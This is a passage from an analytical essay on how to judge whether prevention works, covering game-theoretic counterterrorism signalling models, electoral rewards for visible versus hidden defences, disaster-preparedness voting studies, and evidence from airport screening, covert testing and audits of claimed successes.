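Voters draw the opposite inference about a left-wing incumbent. Suppose he takes mild measures in the same example. The voter at first puts the probability that he is a dove at 74%. A term without an attack lowers it to 66%, and an attack raises it to 98%. Di Lonardo finds that attacks generally improve the reputation of right-wing incumbents and damage that of left-wing ones, so left-wing governments respond to threats more aggressively to show that voters can trust them.

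Di Lonardo also considers measures that voters can't see. When no attack comes, voters then have reason to think a right-wing incumbent is more likely to be a hawk than they thought at first, because hawks prevent more attacks, and after an attack they have reason to think it less likely. The inference is weaker than when the policy is public, since voters have to guess the measures from the result.

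The European record does not fully fit the model. *Electoral and partisan cycles in counterterrorism*, a study of Western European democracies between 1950 and 2004, finds that only right-wing governments increased their counterterrorism activity as elections approached. That doesn't refute Di Lonardo outright, because left-wing governments could have been more aggressive throughout their terms without doing more before elections. But a left-wing government that wanted to reassure voters would have had good reason to do more just before they voted.

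### When the government expects a weak enemy

The government often doesn't know how serious the threat is, though the discussion so far has assumed it does. Its mistakes also affect the record of attacks. *Counterterrorism Policy in an Uncertain World* (Di Lonardo and Dragu, 2021) shows that a successful attack is more likely when the government expects a group with a low capacity for violence than when it expects one with a high capacity.

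That seems backwards, but the earlier numbers show one way in which it can happen. Heavy measures save 8 units if the threat is high and cost 5 in any case, so a government that doesn't know the threat should take them only if the probability of a high threat is above 5/8, or 62.5%. If it puts the probability at 60%, it takes mild measures, and the chance of an attack is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 31%.

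A country that puts the probability of a high threat at 65% takes heavy measures, and its chance of being attacked is only about 7%. A more threatened country can be safer than a less threatened one, even when neither is near the dividing line for heavy measures. A country with a 30% chance of a high threat is attacked 16% of the time, and one with a 90% chance only 9% of the time.

Di Lonardo and Dragu note that their result matters for how people judge governments and security agencies. If one country suffers fewer attacks than another, it may have faced the greater danger and prepared for it. The other country's government may have made a sensible decision with the information it had. Voters who only count attacks would reward the first government because it had more reason to worry.

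### When the attackers send the signal

In another group of models, the terrorists know something the government doesn't, and an attack is the signal. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe one that Lapan and Sandler published in 1993. A group knows its own resources, but the government has to guess them from the scale of the group's attacks. If the government knew the group could eventually force it to surrender, it would do best to concede at once and avoid the damage. Because the government doesn't know, the group has a reason to look strong. A large first attack may persuade the government to give in, but it uses up resources, leaving the group with less for later attacks if the government doesn't concede.

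In the resulting partly pooling equilibrium, the government surrenders to any group whose first attacks exceed a certain threshold. It will sometimes regret this, because a group just above the threshold may have used up most of its resources.

In *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence*, Arce and Sandler (2007) instead model uncertainty about the group's aims. A political group uses violence to win concessions, while a militant one is committed to violence. In a pooling equilibrium, the government can't tell them apart and can make two mistakes. It may concede to a political group that would not have attacked again, which Arce and Sandler call P-regret. Or it may refuse to concede to a militant group that then attacks on a larger scale, which they call M-regret.

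They measure the value of intelligence by how much of this regret it would avoid. The same method can be applied to the earlier example. A government that knew only that the chance of a high threat was 30% would take mild measures. If the threat turned out to be high, it would expect to lose 10 units, compared with 7 under heavy measures, including the cost of those measures. It would therefore regret its choice by 3 units in 30% of cases, so knowing the threat for certain would be worth 0.9 units. A quiet term would be worth much less, because it would only reduce the probability of a high threat to 18%, and the government would still take mild measures.

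Even large attacks may not reveal how militant a group is. In *Terrorist Spectaculars* (2010), Arce and Sandler treat spectacular attacks as a pooling outcome, in which more and less militant groups act the same way, so the government can't tell from past attacks which kind it faces.

A group may also prefer to look weak. Hendel (2012), in *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't*, models a terrorist organisation that wants to grow. It can carry out small attacks with few resources, or prepare a large one over two periods. Successful attacks attract recruits, but the government also learns something about the group's size from an attack in the first period and sets its second-period spending accordingly. A large group may therefore imitate a small one to avoid provoking a crackdown before its main attack. Hendel finds that a government can be right to spend more after a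 period without an attack than after a period with a small attack, because the small attack may show that the group lacks the means for a large one.

This resembles Earl Warren's argument in 1942 that the lack of sabotage was ominous, but Hendel's government knows that a terrorist organisation exists and is uncertain only about its size. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the group is large, and that a small group makes a small attack in the first period with probability 0.6, while a large group, which is biding its time, does so with probability 0.1. After a quiet period, the chance that the group is large rises to 36%. After a small attack, it falls to 4%. Quiet can be alarming here because a small attack would have been reassuring. This reasoning doesn't support Warren's argument, since he would have taken any sabotage as proof of danger.

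Hendel supports this argument with the real case of German right-wing terrorists who murdered foreign shop owners over several years without publicly claiming responsibility. A group that advertises its strength would have claimed the murders.

A group may even stop attacking in order to signal its intentions. In *Terrorist Signalling and the End of Violence*, Ferguson (2012) models peacemaking as a signal that weakens the group sending it, such as a ceasefire or the surrender of weapons. A group that wants a political settlement is more willing to weaken itself militarily than one committed to violence. But the violent group might call a ceasefire as a trick. The Basque separatist group ETA bombed Madrid's Barajas airport while it was in formal peace talks with the Spanish government. Ferguson finds pooling equilibria, in which both types of group act alike and the government learns nothing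 from peacemaking, and a separating equilibrium, in which the government can use it to tell them apart.

Ferguson argues that the earlier models fit a conflict that opens with one spectacular attack but are less suited to long campaigns. The government in these models sits "twiddling its thumbs" until the first attack, and each side knows exactly how the other will respond. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland carried on with what it regarded as normal operations rather than pausing after each British move to choose its next one. Ferguson still thinks a game with a single round of signals is a reasonable way to study terrorism, but his objections are a good reason not to treat any one model's equilibrium as a forecast.

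### What the results depend on

All of these calculations assume that people update their beliefs rationally. A voter who takes every term without an attack as proof of success, or who never thinks about attacks that didn't happen, will reach different conclusions. Whether real electorates behave like the voters in the models is an empirical question.

They also assume a known prior. In the example, everyone began at 30%. Suppose instead that a sceptic begins at 5% and a worried voter at 70%, and that every government takes heavy measures. After four quiet terms, the sceptic is at about 4% and the worried voter at 62%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, yet they disagree almost as much as before. For terrorism, decades of past attacks give them some shared evidence about the prior, but such evidence is harder to find for AI harms that have never occurred.

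Voters must also agree about how well the measures work. Someone who thinks heavy measures are useless will treat a quiet term under them like one under mild measures, and will lower the probability of a high threat from 30% to 18%. Someone who trusts the measures will lower it only to 28%. Two people who began with the same view of the threat can therefore disagree about it after a quiet term, each believing that events have supported their opinion of the measures.

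Equilibrium adds a stronger assumption, that voters know how each type of government behaves. Suppose every government takes heavy measures, such as posting soldiers in stations, but voters believe that only governments facing a high threat do so. When voters see the soldiers, they will be certain that the threat is high, although its true probability is 30%. They will stay certain however many terms pass without an attack, because they will attribute the lack of attacks entirely to the soldiers.

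Some results also depend on what voters would think if a government did something that neither type was expected to do. Bayes' rule can't be applied in that case, because it would require dividing by zero. Di Lonardo uses a common assumption called the Intuitive Criterion, under which the voter dismisses any type that could not gain from the surprising action. In his model this rules out pooling by right-wing incumbents on aggressive measures. If one of them unexpectedly chose moderate measures, the voter would conclude that she wasn't a hawk, and an unbiased incumbent facing a low threat would take advantage of that. If the voter instead reacted with suspicion, it could be too risky for the incumbent to be the first to relax the measures.

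## Do elections reward prevention that leaves nothing to see?

Voters have to decide whether to re-elect a government even when they can't tell why its term passed without an attack, and the government knows this when it chooses how to protect them. Airline passengers all see the airport scanners, but hardly anyone knows about an informer inside a terrorist group, who is useful only while he stays secret. If voters give credit only for what they see, a government that wants to stay in office has a reason to buy more scanners even when informers would prevent more attacks.

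### Visible and hidden defences

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models this choice as a game between voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The model deals with how the government uses its resources, whereas signalling models mostly deal with what a government knows about the threat.

The government divides those resources between observable defences, such as airport scanners, which protect against one tactic, and general defences, such as intelligence work, which voters can't observe. It may also want some of the money for its own purposes, which economists call rent-seeking. If one tactic is well defended against, the terrorists can switch to another. Voters then judge the government at an election.

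Bueno de Mesquita finds that when the government and voters want different things, electoral pressure makes the government spend more on observable defences than would be best for society.

An invented example, simpler than his model, shows why sensible voters might accept such a result. The government has 10 units to spend. If it spends nothing, the chance of a successful attack during its term is 60%. Each unit of general defence lowers that chance by 3 percentage points. Each unit of observable defence lowers it by 5 points, but only for one tactic. The terrorists always use the tactic most likely to succeed, so observable defences help only if the government covers every tactic.

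| Tactics available to the terrorists | Chance of an attack if all 10 units go to observable defences, spread evenly | Chance if all 10 go to general defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 55% | 30% |

With ten tactics to cover, the government should put everything into general defences. But voters can't see whether it has done so, and it could keep the 10 units and claim to have spent them on intelligence. Voters see only whether an attack happens. The chance of a term without an attack is 70% if the government spent the money and 40% if it kept it, so a voter who was 50% confident that the government was honest would be only 64% confident after a term without an attack.

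Suppose voters re-elect the government if its term passes without an attack and remove it otherwise. Spending the money on prevention then raises the government's chance of re-election by 30 points. If another term is worth 20 units to it, that gain is worth 6 units, less than the 10 it would have to spend. The government therefore keeps the money, and the chance of an attack stays at 60%.

Voters can do slightly better by making re-election depend on spending 10 units on observable defences. The government will spend them because office is worth 20. This lowers the chance of an attack from 60% to 55%. The same money could have lowered it by 30 points if spent on other defences, but without the voters' condition the risk would not have fallen at all.

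If office were worth more than about 33 units, the government would spend honestly on general defences just to improve its chance of a quiet term. Bueno de Mesquita likewise concludes that voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable, for example by demanding less of the government in areas other than security. He finds that overspending on observable defences is particularly severe when the government cares a lot about rents, when it cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have many tactics. The argument depends on attackers switching tactics, and researchers can check whether they do against the history of terrorism.

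### When spending looks suspicious

Visible spending on prevention can also lose a government votes. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a model to explain weak policies on natural disasters and climate change. In the model, politicians know more about their own motives than voters do. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than they should, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

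Another invented example shows how suspicion could produce this outcome. One politician in five is corrupt and always builds a flood wall, because a friend will get the contract. The others build one only when the town needs it, which is half the time. If voters see a wall going up, the chance that the incumbent is corrupt rises from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

Voters prefer a new candidate, who has only a 20% chance of being corrupt. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs therefore stop building walls. After that, only corrupt politicians build them, so voters are right to remove anyone who does. Everyone knows that honest incumbents are leaving some towns unprotected, but no single voter or politician can gain by behaving differently.

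Visible spending helps a government win re-election in Bueno de Mesquita's model but counts against the government here, because voters fear different things in the two cases. Seeing the money spent reassures voters who worry that the government will pocket it, but may not reassure those who worry about who profits from the contract.

### When everyone wants the same thing

Elections can reduce security even if nobody is corrupt and everyone shares the same aim. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* (Dragu and Polborn, 2009) models a government, a representative voter and a minority community from which terrorists try to recruit. All three want to prevent attacks. The government chooses how aggressive to make its measures, and the community chooses how much to cooperate, for instance by reporting suspicious behaviour. Aggressive measures yield some information, but they also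 burden innocent members of the community, who then cooperate less.

Suppose that the chance of an attack is 10% when policing is restrained and the community cooperates. Harsh policing lowers it by 4 points and takes the government 2 units of effort, while a loss of cooperation raises it by 10 points. The community cooperates only if policing is restrained. If preventing an attack is worth 40 units to the government, harsh policing gains it 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 units, less than the effort required, so it chooses restraint. Now suppose voters become more likely to remove a government that fails to prevent an attack, which raises the value of preventing one to 60 units. Harsh policing now gains the government 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 units, so it adopts it. The community stops cooperating, and the chance of an attack rises to 16%.

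The government would be better off if it could promise restraint, but the community has no reason to believe the promise because the government gains by breaking it once people cooperate. Dragu and Polborn show that letting the government act first doesn't solve this unless the community can observe its policy perfectly, which is implausible when much of the policy is secret surveillance. They suggest that courts that can restrain the government could make a country safer. If the government could bind itself in this way, stronger electoral incentives would always reduce the chance of an attack.

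Dragu and Polborn argue that harsh measures alienate people. They cite a fivefold increase in police searches of British Asians after the attempted 2007 bombings in London and Glasgow, and they quote Maajid Nawaz, a former Islamist recruiter, who said that the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks let him persuade people "a lot faster". These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that the lost cooperation outweighed whatever the police learned.

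### What American voters rewarded

Natural disasters provide better data on voters than terrorism does, because they are frequent and strike some places and not others. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes for American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They adjusted for national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so that counties that always vote for one party wouldn't distort the result.

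Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but they detected no reward for preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Healy and Malhotra did not detect an electoral reward for preparedness spending, but their results do indicate that any such reward is smaller than the one for relief spending. On the scale they used for both, their estimate for relief is 0.45, with a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.71. The interval for preparedness runs from about −0.34 to 0.07, so its upper end is well below the lower end of the interval for relief. That makes the result more informative than the trial of chatbots and laboratory novices, which may have failed to detect an effect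 only because it was too small.

The neglected spending appears to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million in that cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. Including later savings, they put the total at about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and that flood walls and similar investments lose 6% of their value each year.

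The margin of error is wide, with total savings ranging from about $3 to $27 for each dollar spent. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Even $3 would still be a good return, yet the United States was spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

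Healy and Malhotra considered several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Voters did not reward even projects completed within one term, which suggests the problem isn't that projects finish under a later president. Spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as earlier spending, which is evidence against short memories. Larger projects earned no more credit than small ones. Another possible reason is that voters can't observe how much damage a flood would have done without the flood wall, whereas anyone who receives a cheque knows what it is worth. This explanation could not be tested directly with the spending data.

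The best-supported explanation is that voters responded to who received the money. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris, was also visible, but it earned no more votes than preparedness did. Part of the apparent preference for relief over preparedness may therefore be a preference for private payments over public goods. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would have rewarded more of it.

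In the same data, counties that had suffered little damage were not significantly more favourable to the president's party than those that had suffered a lot. The estimated penalty for damage roughly doubled when Healy and Malhotra counted only damage from the year before the election, so there may be a small effect. Even so, a president could expect little electoral benefit from preventing a flood.

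Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". But rewarding relief isn't necessarily foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that a disaster changes what voters can learn about an incumbent, so their votes may change even if they don't blame her for the disaster. For example, voters can see how well a government copes with a hurricane only when one hits. This argument explains less well why voters rewarded cheques but not debris removal, since both would reveal something about the government's competence.

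### What voters say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and didn't ask people their opinions.

In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20% said the opposite. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned the distinction, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, so not many could have been repeating what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

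Gilens and colleagues then described a governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised disaster spending, funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to raise it. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

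People may be more generous in a survey than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of legislatures' general election measures on all subjects over a similar period. These results count against the idea that voters usually reject prevention, but they don't show that it is more popular than other causes. If each measure had a 75% chance of passing, at least 9 of 11 would pass about 46% of the time.

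Some of these votes followed a disaster, when support may have been unusually high. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californians voted for Proposition 1E, which provided $4.1 billion for flood control. Gilens and colleagues note that a poll two weeks earlier predicted the result fairly well, which suggests that people meant what they told pollsters. Healy and Malhotra cite the same vote as a sign that voters support prevention once a catastrophe has made the danger vivid, which could also be true.

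If voters want prevention, they may fail to reward it because they rarely hear about it, as Gilens and colleagues suggest. Reporters cover the rescue after a flood, but seldom the maintenance of a levee that held. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, which would give them little reason to publicise their preparations.

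### Where the findings conflict

The election data and the surveys are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted with what they already knew, while Gilens and colleagues measured how people said they would vote after being told what the governor had done. The dispute is over whether the missing votes reveal indifference, and the surveys are better evidence on that point because they asked people directly.

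It is less certain that publicity would turn this support into votes. A real governor's opponents would describe the same spending as waste. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats held the presidency, and the change in their vote share from the previous election was 1.9 percentage points better in those communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

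Gailmard and Patty expect voters to punish an incumbent who spends more on prevention, but the survey's respondents rewarded one, and most didn't find the risk of corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief. But the survey gave them no particular reason to suspect the governor's motives, so the model may still describe places where voters have such reasons.

Bueno de Mesquita predicts too much spending on prevention, and Healy and Malhotra find too little, but they describe different measures. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as a highly visible exception to the neglect they found, and suggest that it may receive too much attention. A government that responds to voters could spend too much on airport scanners and, at the same time, too little on levees.

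### Reassurance

William Shelby and Aaron Hoffman ran three experiments to test whether governments can make people feel safer by telling them about counterterrorism. Hoffman describes them in *People feel safer when they see effective counterterrorism policies in action* (2018). Participants read a news story that the researchers wrote about preventing terrorism on a university campus, saw an announcement by the Israeli military that it had killed a senior Hamas commander, or watched an Israeli video of a counterterrorism exercise. In all three experiments, the messages raised people's confidence that the government could protect them.

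In the experiment with the video, a third of participants watched a CNN report about an attack on a bus in Israel, a third watched the report followed by the exercise, and the rest watched nothing. People who saw only the report were the least willing to travel to Israel. Those who also saw the exercise were about as willing as those who had seen nothing, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

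Israel was equally dangerous for all three groups, and the videos were assigned at random, so the difference in willingness to travel came from the videos. Footage of an exercise doesn't show how many attacks the soldiers have prevented. An army with poor defences could film an equally impressive exercise, so the footage should do little to change a careful viewer's estimate of the risk.

Reassurance can still be worthwhile. Hoffman considers terrorism a minor threat to most people, and argues that fear of it leads them to avoid travel, give up liberties and support aggressive policies that often backfire. He also argues that people feel less secure when they see a government confront terrorists ineffectively, so confidence may respond to obvious failure. But the experiments varied what people saw without varying how well anyone was protected, so they give no reason to treat public confidence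 as a measure of whether a safeguard works, especially when the government chooses which of its efforts to show.

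## How have other fields tested whether prevention worked?

Computer security advice often takes the form "if you don't do this, you are not secure". Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, showed that no observation can refute such a claim. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that is secure without the measure. But a secure system is one that will never suffer a bad outcome, and nobody can observe that in advance. However long the system runs without trouble, a defender of the measure can reply that the attack has not happened yet.

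By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep a system secure. Lists of safeguards tend to grow because a new kind of attack is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is a reason to drop one. For example, experts tell people to use a different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone who did this for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 places of pi.

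A more modest claim is that a measure improves security without being essential. Researchers could test this by comparing people who use the measure with people who don't, but equal outcomes wouldn't prove it useless. The measure may help only in an event that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If one user in a million falls victim each year and a measure halves that risk, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 47 million user-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

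Herley proposes that supporters state beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions occur and no difference appears, their claim is false. The conditions have to be precise, because nobody can ever show that a vague one, such as an attacker being "sufficiently motivated", was met.

Herley's argument is about strict refutation, but a claim can become improbable without being refuted. He says he has used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. Those years count as evidence against the claim only if it includes a number, for example that attackers guess one in five such passwords each year. At that rate, the chance of fifteen years without incident would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5%.

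### Before and after the metal detectors

Airport screening is the best-known case where researchers could compare attacks before and after a measure began. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 124 hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972. On 5 January 1973 the government began requiring airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the following three years.

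At the earlier rate of about 25 hijackings a year, the chance of one or none in 1973 would be less than one in a billion if hijackings were independent. They were not fully independent, since hijackers copied one another, but the fall is still far too large to be chance. Something must have changed, though we can't tell what from the fall alone.

Several things had changed at about the same time. Six weeks after the searches began, the United States and Cuba, which had been the hijackers' main destination, signed a treaty under which each would extradite or punish hijackers. Courts were imposing much longer sentences, averaging almost 30 years for hijackers convicted between 1972 and 1974. Hijackers who demanded a ransom and a parachute had succeeded in only one of eighteen attempts, and they had stopped trying by the end of 1972, before the searches became compulsory.

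Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. Landes tested this by using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that there would have been 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 if the fad had been half as strong, and 68 to 78 fewer if the authorities had caught 80% of hijackers instead of 45%. He also found that changes in American enforcement had no significant effect on hijackings abroad. An apparent effect should have shown up if a worldwide fad had caused the declines both in America and abroad.

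The raw counts support the same conclusion. Hijackings outside the United States fell from about 35 a year to 14, or by 60%, while American ones fell by 89%. If American hijackings had also fallen by 60%, there would have been about 40 from 1973 to 1976 instead of 11. This comparison may understate the effect of screening, because airports in other countries installed metal detectors too. But it can't separate the effect of the detectors from that of the Cuban treaty, which also applied mainly to American flights.

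Later work supports the view that metal detectors helped prevent hijackings. In *Testing a rational choice model*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analysed what made a new hijacking attempt more or less likely at any given time. They concluded that attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made arrest more certain.

### What the attackers did instead

Terrorists could choose other targets, so a fall in hijackings doesn't mean that people were safer from terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler examined quarterly figures for international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They predicted the level of each type of attack from the recent history of all types, then tested whether that level shifted when a policy began. This method can detect terrorists switching from one type of attack to another, which a study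 of hijackings alone would miss.

After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Fortifying American embassies similarly led, in the long run, to fewer sieges in which attackers took hostages inside a building, but more assassinations. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that attackers waited for diplomats to leave the embassy grounds.

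Economists call this substitution, and criminologists call it displacement. It makes sense if terrorists want ransom, publicity or the release of prisoners, since a kidnapping can bring all of these without requiring them to get past a metal detector. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did.

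Hijackers also found ways past the detectors. Some carried plastic guns, and in the early 1980s others carried bottles of what they said was flammable liquid and threatened to set themselves and the passengers on fire. So a safeguard that worked in 1973 could fail a few years later even if no one had changed it.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, point to a long tradition of crime-prevention research in which displacement, or substitution, is far from inevitable. Crime sometimes falls even in places that the measure was not meant to protect. Whether attackers switch depends on how well the alternatives serve their purpose, so researchers have to check each case. If attackers do switch, a government that counts only the attacks its safeguard was designed to stop will overstate its success.

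### Why a review of 20,000 works ended with seven

A single study may be wrong, so researchers in medicine and social policy conduct systematic reviews. They search for every study of a question, discard those that fall below a standard set in advance, and combine the results of the rest. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a systematic review written for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes such reviews.

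Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only 354 seemed even remotely to discuss an evaluation of a counterterrorism measure. Closer reading and a search for the full texts left 80, of which 21 made at least a minimal attempt to test whether a measure had an effect. Ten of those 21 used a moderately rigorous method, such as comparing places with and without the measure or tracking attacks over time while allowing for other influences. The researchers set aside three medical studies, on smallpox, anthrax and nerve agents, which left seven. Of the peer-reviewed articles they classified, 96% were opinion or theory.

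For airport screening, the combined results were as follows. The figures are changes in the number of events per period, usually a quarter.

| Type of event | Average change after screening | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings together | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The last row doesn't show that screening was useless, because its interval includes nearly three fewer events per period as well as one more. The row also gives every event equal weight, although the four hijackings of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and many kidnappings kill nobody. All the studies except Landes's relied mainly on the same chronologies of terrorism, and several shared authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data. Lum and colleagues warned that their averages were only illustrative.

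The review found no clear effect from fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats. Military retaliation, such as the 1986 American air raid on Libya, was followed by more attacks in the short run.

Lum and colleagues had no access to secret government reports, so intelligence agencies may have done good evaluations of their own work that outsiders can't see. The US Justice Department rates airport screening as "promising" against hijackings on its CrimeSolutions website, but cautions that four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so their results may not apply to today's airports.

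Researchers have published many more evaluations since 2006, but van Um and Pisoiu argued in *Dealing with uncertainty* (2015) that these had created an "illusion of knowledge". Most of the evaluations were about Israel, Britain or the United States, and they measured success in different ways. For example, one supporter of American drone strikes cited about 3,300 militants killed. Critics cited civilian deaths and new recruits to militant groups, so the two sides could disagree about whether the strikes worked even if all their figures were correct.

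Van Um and Pisoiu separate the output, outcome and impact of a policy. If a government wants to cut off terrorists' money, its output is a law that lets officials freeze bank accounts. The outcome is the money frozen and the resulting shortage of funds. The impact is fewer attacks. Officials can easily count outputs, and often outcomes, but neither guarantees an impact, because a group may find another source of money or replace a leader who has been killed.

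After researchers measure a change in terrorist activity, they still have to work out whether a particular counterterrorism measure caused it. Van Um and Pisoiu call this the attribution problem. Governments usually adopt several measures at once, and terrorists may pause for their own reasons, such as an internal quarrel or preparations for a larger attack. One study that van Um and Pisoiu criticise compared violence in Afghanistan before and after the killing of militant leaders, without considering other policies in force at the time. Researchers can account for the alternative explanations they think of, but there may always be others they have missed.

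### Attacking the safeguard on purpose

Researchers who can't wait for enough real attacks can stage mock ones. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints. ABC News reported in June that they had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

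Airport checkpoints caught only three of 70 testers, even though nobody had hijacked or blown up an American airliner in the nearly fourteen years since 2001. The 95% interval for the share of testers they would catch is about 1% to 12%. The tests were better evidence of how well the screeners performed than the lack of successful attacks, which would have suggested that the checkpoints worked well.

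Covert tests avoid Herley's problem because they check a precise claim, that if someone carries this object through this checkpoint, the screeners will find it. They also supply the attempts that a quiet period lacks. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy. Each of the 67 failures was a counterexample that showed the TSA something it could fix.

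But the tests measured only whether screeners would catch someone who tried, not how many people would have tried without checkpoints. A would-be hijacker doesn't know the failure rate, and may be deterred because he expects to be caught. Intelligence work and locked cockpit doors may also have prevented attacks, or there may have been few attackers to stop. The results rule out only one explanation for the lack of attacks, that screeners were catching most of the bombs and weapons people brought.

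The results also depend on who does the testing. Government investigators who know the procedures may find weaknesses that an ordinary criminal would miss, so a high failure rate can exaggerate the danger from amateurs. Testers with little imagination can make the danger look smaller than it is. Results from 70 attempts are also not reliable evidence about methods that nobody tried.

### Checking the successes that officials claim

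Officials often say that they have stopped attacks but can't discuss them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that its surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities around the world, a claim the public could not check.

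The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, could check the figure of 54 because its members could read classified files. In its January 2014 report, the board noted that the figure covered two programmes, one that collected the telephone records and another that intercepted the communications of foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the 54 cases had any connection with the telephone records.

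The Board examined those 12 cases and asked what would have happened without the records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. But he was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

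In a second report that July, the Board judged the other programme, which intercepted foreigners' communications, to be valuable. The total of 54 was misleading because it combined the two programmes, which made one appear to share the other's success. Similarly, if a company lists attacks that "our safeguards" stopped, readers need to know which safeguard stopped each one and whether another would have done so.

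Two of the Board's five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the telephone programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme shouldn't have to prove that it has already been the key to stopping an unknown plot, and that its benefits should be judged over a longer period. She had a point, since an unused fire extinguisher may still be worth keeping. But her defence set no date or condition for judging the programme, and Herley says no evidence can refute a defence of that kind. Brand could have met his objection by saying what the programme should achieve and by when.

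An audit of claimed successes also leaves out attacks that people never planned because they feared surveillance, since those leave no files. And the auditors still have to judge what would have happened without the surveillance. They can only give an opinion on whether the FBI would have found the man in San Diego anyway, though it is a far better informed opinion than the public could have formed.

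### How many attacks would justify the cost?

When nobody knows how many attacks a programme has prevented, analysts can still calculate how many it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this break-even analysis to American domestic security spending, which exceeded $1 trillion in the decade after 2001.

Let C be the extra spending per year, D the damage from one successful attack, and R the amount by which the spending lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The spending breaks even if the number of attempted attacks per year is

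N = C / (R × D).

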